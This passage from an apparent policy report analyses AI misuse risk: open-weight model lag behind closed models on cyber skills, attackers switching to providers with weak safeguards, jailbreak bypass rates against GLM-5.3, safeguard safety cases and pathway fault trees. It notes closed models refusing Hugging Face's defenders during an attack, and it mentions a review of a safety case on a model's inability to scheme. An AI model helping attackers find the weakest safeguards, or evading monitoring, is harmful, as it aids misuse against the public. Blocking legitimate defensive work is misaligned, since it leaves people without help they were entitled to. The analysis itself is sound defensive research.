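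Criminologists call the opposite effect diffusion of benefits. On the Kirkholt public housing estate, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries across the whole estate. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute such effects partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends. A burglar who has heard about new precautions on an estate but doesn't know which houses have them may avoid every house there.

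These percentages are rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Fewer than half of the evaluations in its collection had looked for either effect. The 26% figure for displacement is a share of observations, not of crimes. An evaluation that only measures crime in neighbouring streets would also miss burglars who switch to fraud.

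Burglars often don't switch when one pathway is blocked, but terrorist groups sometimes do. A plausible reason is that many burglaries are opportunistic, while a terrorist group has an aim it can pursue in several ways. The most serious kinds of AI misuse probably attract people more like terrorists than burglars, though fraud attracts many opportunists.

Diffusion also depends on offenders not knowing how far the safeguards extend. A would-be misuser can learn within minutes whether a model will answer him, but he can't so easily find out who is keeping records or what they do with them. If the burglary research carries over, visible refusals should mostly send people to other models, while monitoring they can't see may deter some of them from using any model.

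### How far open-weight models trail

The obvious alternative for an attacker who can no longer get help from a hosted model is an open-weight model, and its value depends on how far it trails the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

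AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model in this field, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

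Two later estimates also differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own cyber index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general capability on 3 December and found a lag of 93 days.

| Estimate | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
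| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Part of the variation comes from when the lag is measured. The model that Raschka ranked first among open-weight models was 64 days behind when its weights were released. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An estimate made on release day will therefore be lower than one made between releases.

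The choice of test matters as well. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. (It also warns that the companies that host open-weight models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.)

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could widen to about nine months because of tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to chips and stronger defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026, and that they don't cover other capabilities. Defenders therefore can't assume that the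 cyber figure also applies to biology.

A model's average lag behind the leading models can also hide the lack of a particular ability. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten runs. But in 41 tests of whether a model could exploit a known flaw, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which the leading models reached in 20 tests on average. An attacker who needed that outcome would have gained little by switching to Kimi K3, however small its lag on a general index.

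### What a few months are worth

A safeguard that exists only on hosted models limits misuse of each new capability until an open-weight model matches it. After that, the safeguard affects only attackers who don't switch and capabilities that open-weight models still lack. If open-weight models stay five months behind, attackers who switch always have whatever the best closed models could do five months earlier.

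Events in 2026 roughly followed this pattern. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 was available with similarly strong abilities and, by their account, no meaningful safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so they have a stake in this judgement. Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag is longer than five months, which suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview.

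Whether five months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders act. If they patch half of the remaining systems each month, as in the earlier example, a four-month lag leaves 6% exposed and a seven-month lag leaves less than 1%. But publishing a patch also gives attackers information. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Once a developer publishes a fix, the risk depends on how long users take to get it.

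Delay also gives an attacker's plan time to collapse. People lose interest, quarrel, run out of money or attract police attention. If 5% of the remaining plans collapse each month, a four-month wait stops 19% of them and a seven-month wait stops 30%, even if the open-weight model that then arrives is just as helpful. Delay only helps against plans that begin before that model is available, since anyone who starts later doesn't have to wait.

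The wait may be longer for people who want to run a model privately. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier. The largest open-weight models need much more powerful hardware. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an @IT article in Japanese about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that running Kimi K3 locally isn't realistic. An attacker can rent computers or use a company that hosts the model, but the provider may then have records of what the attacker did.

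### One provider with weak safeguards

An attacker needs help from only one hosted model, so H is itself an OR over all the providers whose models are good enough. Suppose there are five. Four of them stop 95% of harmful requests and the fifth stops 20%. What the attacker knows makes a large difference:

| Attacker's approach | Chance of getting help | If the four strong providers stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
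| Picks one provider at random | 20% | 17% |
| Knows which is weakest and goes there | 80% | 80% |
| Tries all five, with independent results | 84% | 81% |

An informed attacker will use the least careful of the five providers, so better filters at the other four won't reduce his chance of success. Bringing the fifth up to their standard would reduce it from 80% to 5%. This supports setting minimum standards across an industry and testing the worst provider as carefully as the best.

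If a provider with weak safeguards also publishes its model's weights, the problem is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

A provider with weak safeguards doesn't undo the others' work if its model can't do what the attacker needs. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive tasks in the joint UK and US tests, but it still failed at the hardest part. So the provider that matters is the least careful of those with a sufficiently capable model. A company well ahead of the others can protect its newest capabilities alone while its lead lasts. A provider that rarely refuses may still keep records and respond to police requests, so U remains uncertain.

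### Who switches and who gives up

One argument that blocking help from hosted models is futile is that capable people can easily switch to another model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, in July 2026, the company tried to use leading closed models in its defence. According to @IT, their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used a GLM model instead. An attacker with comparable skills could presumably switch just as fast, and under less time pressure. The episode also shows that safeguards push honest users to other models, and these users may need help sooner than the attacker does.

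The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, and a critic called Papadatos. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since a large technology company can use an open-weight model to find and fix its weaknesses quickly, while a hospital may have nobody to fix them.

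The case for blocking hosted help anyway is that most people aren't as capable as Hugging Face's engineers. Some will give up when the best-known chatbot refuses. Others will spend weeks on a worse model, make mistakes that a better one would have corrected, or give themselves away while looking for an alternative. Suppose that a provider's reports lead to the arrest of 10% of those who try the hosted model, and that 40% of the others give up. If the rest switch to the open-weight pathway, the risk falls from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.0216. That is a cut of 57%, compared with 20% if everyone switched.

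That average may overstate the safeguard's benefit, because the people who give up are probably the ones who were least likely to succeed. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, 20 are skilled. With hosted help, a skilled attacker succeeds 20% of the time and an unskilled one 1.25% of the time, which gives five successful attacks. With an open-weight model, both success rates are four-fifths as high. If a safeguard blocks hosted help completely, and every skilled attacker but only a quarter of the unskilled ones switch to the open-weight model, 60 attackers give up. Successful attacks fall only from 5 to 3.4, or by 32%.

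Skill therefore determines both who switches and how much harm they do afterwards. If AI mainly helps people who would otherwise fail, unskilled attackers account for more of the total harm, and blocking help from hosted models prevents more of it. Blocking that help may prevent almost no harm from well-resourced groups and states, which RAND's strategy treats separately.

An attacker can only switch to a route he knows about and can judge. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad may choose a poor model and not find out until the plan fails. But once one person posts which models answer harmful requests, others no longer need to search, so last year's estimate of s may be too low.

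How hard it is to switch depends mostly on the kind of harm. In fraud or a cyberattack, the attacker may only need to send the same requests to another model. If the harm also requires a laboratory and a restricted material, switching models is just as easy but doesn't remove the other obstacles. The attacker would also have to find another supplier, and each new supplier is another chance for someone to notice him.

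## Checking that every pathway has been found and blocked

A blocking set may fail to stop a pathway that the defender hasn't listed. In the six-condition example, removing both kinds of model help (H and O) leaves a risk of 0.010, all of it from the expert with a laboratory. Suppose an unlisted pathway shares no conditions with the others and succeeds with probability 0.02. The remaining risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298, about three times the defender's estimate.

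The omission matters more as the defender blocks the listed pathways. Before any safeguards, the unlisted pathway raises the risk only from 0.079 to 0.098. Once the defender has removed M and L, it accounts for all the remaining risk, and a plan that was expected to reduce risk by 100% reduces it by 80%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise call for searching for other routes before making claims about the overall risk of much larger catastrophes.

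The evidence that a list of pathways is complete has to come from how people made the list and how hard others tried to add to it, because no calculation can reveal a missing pathway.

### How analysts make the lists

Barrett and Baum built their fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe from the published literature. It covers one family of scenarios, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and gains control over humanity. It also includes measures that might prevent this. Each condition in the tree is either true or false, with no probability attached, because they considered many of the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They called the tree version 1.0 and expected to revise it. Readers can check such a tree against its sources, but this would not reveal a pathway that no scholar had written about.

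Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step-by-step pathways for six risks, including weapons misuse and cyberattacks. Each pathway runs from a hazard, such as a model's dangerous capability, through an event to the harm. Chin compares each risk with a historical precedent, which helps show whether the pathway is plausible. Chin maps an example scenario for each risk and doesn't try to list every scenario, so the comparison can't show that all the pathways have been found.

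A more systematic method is to list every combination of attacker type, target and method of attack, then remove the less useful ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. It drops implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favours those with historical precedents or where AI seems likely to make a difference. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), settles on nine scenarios after several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts.

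A grid like this makes some omissions visible, since critics can see which combinations were discarded and ask why. But it includes only the attackers, targets and methods that somebody thought of. The method's developers, mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, acknowledge a bias towards historically common scenarios but think it may be justified for a forecast of the next 12 months.

For each scenario, they estimate

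expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes from a network of AND and OR gates, like a fault tree. A third kind of gate represents a choice where taking one option rules out the others, like the one faced by the attacker in the previous section who could make only one attempt.

Modellers can add a "leak" to an OR gate, which is the probability that the outcome happens by a pathway outside the model. The unlisted pathway in the example is a leak of 0.02. Murray and colleagues don't claim to have included every pathway, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity. A defender who doesn't know the right value can at least try several. If the risk has to stay below 0.02, removing H and O is enough with a leak of 0.001 but not with a leak of 0.02. The decision then depends on how thoroughly people have searched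 for other pathways, and estimating the known ones more precisely won't settle it.

### How experts checked the models

In the cyber study, a specialist reviewed the baseline risk without AI for each scenario. Nine experts then estimated how AI would change one scenario, discussed their answers and revised them. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and asked a human expert to look for implausible results. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities, but lower for quantities such as the number of attackers.

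The results suggested that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

In one check, researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The check also tested only whether he would notice wrong numbers, not missing pathways. To test for completeness, researchers could delete a known pathway and see whether reviewers point out that it is missing.

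Splitting a risk model into smaller steps can leave out pathways. An expert who estimates a state's overall chance of breaking into a network can allow for methods she hasn't spelled out. If she estimates only specific steps, her figures leave out any method that doesn't follow them. Asking for both estimates gives a rough check, since an overall figure well above the one implied by the steps may mean a pathway is missing.

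Two teams working separately can also estimate how many pathways both have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 pathways and the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the teams have found 14 between them, so about one is still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers tend to overlook the same pathways, which makes the estimate too low.

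These checks are probably easiest in cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, with many incidents to study. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says evaluators have no comparable database of incidents, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends panels that include weapons specialists, biodefence practitioners, and people who can interpret AI tests.

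### From tests of safeguards to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The first is meant to show that the model can't provide dangerous help, and the second that safeguards prevent people from getting it.

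Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through the second form for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than some acceptable amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represent what a person would need to ask on the way to the harm.
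2. Paid testers try to get those requests answered, and the developer records how long it takes them.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, because that would disrupt the test. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester would have lost one.
4. The developer puts the resulting curve, which relates time spent to requests answered, into a model of how long attackers are willing to persist.

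The last step uses the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. The functions p_post and p_pre give the chance of success after a given time, with and without safeguards respectively. The equation means that the same answers give the same chance of success but take longer to get with safeguards.

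Some invented numbers show how this becomes a risk. Suppose ten novices a year attempt the harm. With an unprotected assistant, each needs 40 answers at two a day, which takes 20 days. If half of them persist that long, and each who does has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only one novice in ten persists for the full 80, the expected number falls to 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year.

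Some of this risk would exist anyway. If someone who spent 80 days without the assistant would have a 1% chance, the existing risk is 0.01 successes a year. The assistant therefore adds 0.24 a year without safeguards and 0.04 with them. Multiplying by the damage per success gives a figure to compare with the threshold. (As printed, the paper's formula for the existing risk uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. The definitions around it make clear that the curve for no assistant belongs there.)

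Measuring time, unlike measuring refusal rates, takes account of people who keep trying. But the estimate can become outdated after release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing, pays for reports of new weaknesses, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is heading above the threshold.

To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use the answers. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes a few days, a problem they leave open. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't make the promise.

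### The assumptions behind the conclusion

The risk model has six stated assumptions, "some of which are false", though Clymer and colleagues think a developer can make all of them conservative. The wider argument needs several more claims. These are the ones on which the conclusion most depends:

| Claim | Evidence in the example | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one pathway | Expert assessment of capability tests | A second pathway, or help for people with some training |
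| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert assessment | A useful request that nobody tested |
| Testers are more capable than novices and want to succeed | Hiring, pay and access to information | Testers who get bored or would profit from the release |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | Expert assessment that this is conservative | An assistant that encourages more people to try |
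| The safeguards stay in place | The developer's procedures | Theft of the weights, or a filter that nobody switched on |

The first claim matters most, because all the testing concerns a single pathway. If there is another, even perfect results on the first don't show that it is blocked. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of case is harder to make when there are many pathways to harm. They suggest testing a stand-in task that is particularly easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that, attackers probably can't get help with the harder tasks either. Someone still has to justify the choice of stand-in with data or expert judgement.

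The assumption that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts conflicts with the cyber models of Murray and colleagues, which suggest that AI increases the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success and the damage. In the invented example, if the assistant doubled attempts from 10 to 20, the risk with safeguards would be 0.10 successes a year. The assistant would add 0.09 successes a year instead of 0.04.

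Even a sound safety case of this kind covers only the risk that one assistant adds. In the six-condition example, the safety case is about H, so a developer could make it honestly while {O, M, U} and {E, L} stayed open. Better open-weight models could make the argument easier. If they raised the existing risk from 0.01 to 0.04 and the risk with the assistant stayed at 0.05, the assistant would add only 0.01 instead of 0.04, although the public would be no safer. A government therefore can't learn the total risk by collecting developers' safety cases.

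The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one of several possible approaches. The institute took part in the work and expects developers to revise their cases when new pathways emerge or when parts of a pathway that don't involve AI become easier. For instance, if a restricted material became easy to buy, the assistant's answers would become more dangerous even if the assistant stayed the same.

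### What a test without failures shows

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no attempt succeeding would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If one attempt had succeeded, the limit would be about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the kind of attempt that was tested. If 5% of real attempts use a technique the testers never tried, and it always works, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, even though the test was correct about everything it covered.

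The attempts also have to be independent. If ten testers each try 30 minor variations on one idea, their 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, and ten attempts without a success only show that the success rate is below about 26%. Large numbers of attempts in reports on safeguards are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many different ideas the testers tried.

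Persistence matters here too, since 100 independent attempts at a 1% failure rate give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to the search for pathways, because an expert panel's meetings aren't random samples of the pathways that exist. A panel that meets 300 times without thinking of a new pathway has probably gone over the same familiar ideas many times. Adding members with different backgrounds would be more informative than holding more meetings.

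### What developers publish

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out their capability thresholds and how they will manage severe risks. One developer in the table compiled by Bengio and colleagues bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues object that developers who rely on capability thresholds can't tell how much their safeguards reduce the risk or whether those safeguards are sufficient.

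*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so existing practices could close much of the shortfall.

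The frameworks contain almost nothing on finding unlisted pathways. Every developer scored 10% or less both for processes to identify unknown risks and for using testers' findings to update its risk models. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, because its framework describes threat scenarios and the capabilities that would enable them. No developer published probabilities or severities for its scenarios.

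Stelling and colleagues scored what developers promise in their documents, so a developer could search carefully for unknown risks and get no credit, or get credit for a search it did badly. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. The assessors also work at SaferAI, which helped the company G42 write the framework that came third. They published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

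Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period, so the 34% applies to an older version. Published safety cases can be hard to interpret too. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined an argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developer. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research.

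Clearer frameworks would also be easier to enforce. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a measure, the company can skip that measure without clearly violating the framework.

### Conditions that hold only partly

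A complete list can still mislead if the conditions on it are too crude. Help from a model comes in degrees, but the example treats it as something a person either has or lacks. Suppose filters on the hosted model and filtered training data for the open-weight model limit both to partial answers, so the defender crosses H and O off the list. Someone who combines the two partial answers may still have enough help to cause harm.

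The analyst can deal with this by splitting the conditions for help into levels. Let H₂ and O₂ stand for full help, and H₁ and O₁ for at least partial help. The pathways that involve a model are then {H₂, M, U}, {O₂, M, U} and {H₁, O₁, M, U}. Removing H₂ and O₂ no longer blocks them all, because the third stays open, but removing M still does. The method still works, but every extra level lengthens the list and adds a boundary that someone has to define. The time curves of Clymer and colleagues avoid these boundaries by measuring how long it takes to get help, though they follow only one pathway.

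### Order and timing

A pathway also doesn't show the order of events or how long a condition has to last. For example, an attacker has to go unnoticed throughout the work. If the chance of discovery is 5% a week, a four-week plan has an 81% chance of staying hidden, but a 20-week plan has only a 36% chance. A filter that slows an attacker down therefore makes both H and U less likely. The earlier calculations treated these conditions as independent, so they would miss part of the filter's benefit.

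Engineers can represent time explicitly with Markov models, which follow a system as it moves between states, or with Petri nets, which can also show several processes running at once. Murray and colleagues considered both but chose a network without time steps as a practical compromise for a one-year forecast with little data. Markov models and Petri nets need many states and depend on rates that people can rarely observe.

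The simple model is most reliable when a safeguard removes a condition permanently. If an attacker can never obtain the material, the order of the other steps doesn't matter. The model is least reliable for temporary safeguards, such as early access for defenders or a delay in publishing weights, because the analyst also has to check whether the condition will be missing when the attacker needs it.

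### Organisations that change under pressure

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a more basic criticism. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen when an organisation gradually loses control of a process, often because of pressure to save money or time, while each part still seems to work. In her view, these accidents don't come from a chain of separate failures. A fault tree shows the safeguards as they were when the analyst drew it, so it will look just as reassuring if the same pressure later weakens several of them.

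AI developers show signs of such pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several also measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

In her alternative, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first identifies who controls what, then asks what would happen if each control were missing, wrong, too early, too late or stopped too soon. An analyst who asked this about a supplier's check on buyers would quickly see that the check might finish after the material has been shipped. People working from a list of safeguards that includes "the supplier checks buyers" could miss this for years.

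Chin recommends STPA for risks that arise from feedback and interactions, and traditional methods for linear risks. He classifies weapons misuse as linear because a person deliberately follows a series of steps towards the harm. That is a reasonable argument for describing the attacker's actions as a pathway, but a weaker one for describing the safeguards that way, because they depend on companies, suppliers and governments that respond to one another.

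An analyst can include commercial pressure in a pathway model as a shared cause that makes several safeguards more likely to fail, just as an attacker's skill can affect several steps. But the networks usually used for these models don't allow loops, so they can't directly represent how a long period without incidents leads to complacency, then to weaker safeguards and eventually to an incident. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for safety cases that cover a system throughout its life. In practice, that means giving someone responsibility for each safeguard in the blocking set and testing regularly that it still works.

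### When a checklist is enough

The full expert procedure of Murray and colleagues takes scarce specialists up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. Often a checklist would lead to the same decision. If every known pathway needs the same condition and the defender can reliably remove it, the defender doesn't need an algorithm to find the blocking set. The same is true if all the available safeguards are cheap and place little burden on honest users, because the defender can adopt them all.

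A checklist is also better than a fault tree at finding some kinds of failure. A monthly check on every kind of traffic, unlike a more detailed fault tree, might have revealed that Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running on contractors' conversations.

The pathway method is most useful when the defender can't put every safeguard in place, or when the pathways have little in common. In the six-condition example, a checklist with one item each for safeguards on models, materials and monitoring could be fully ticked while the pathway {E, L} remained open. A better checklist has one line for each pathway, showing the condition the defender has removed, the evidence that it is gone and the date of the last test. It also needs a line for pathways nobody has listed, showing who last looked for them and what they tried.
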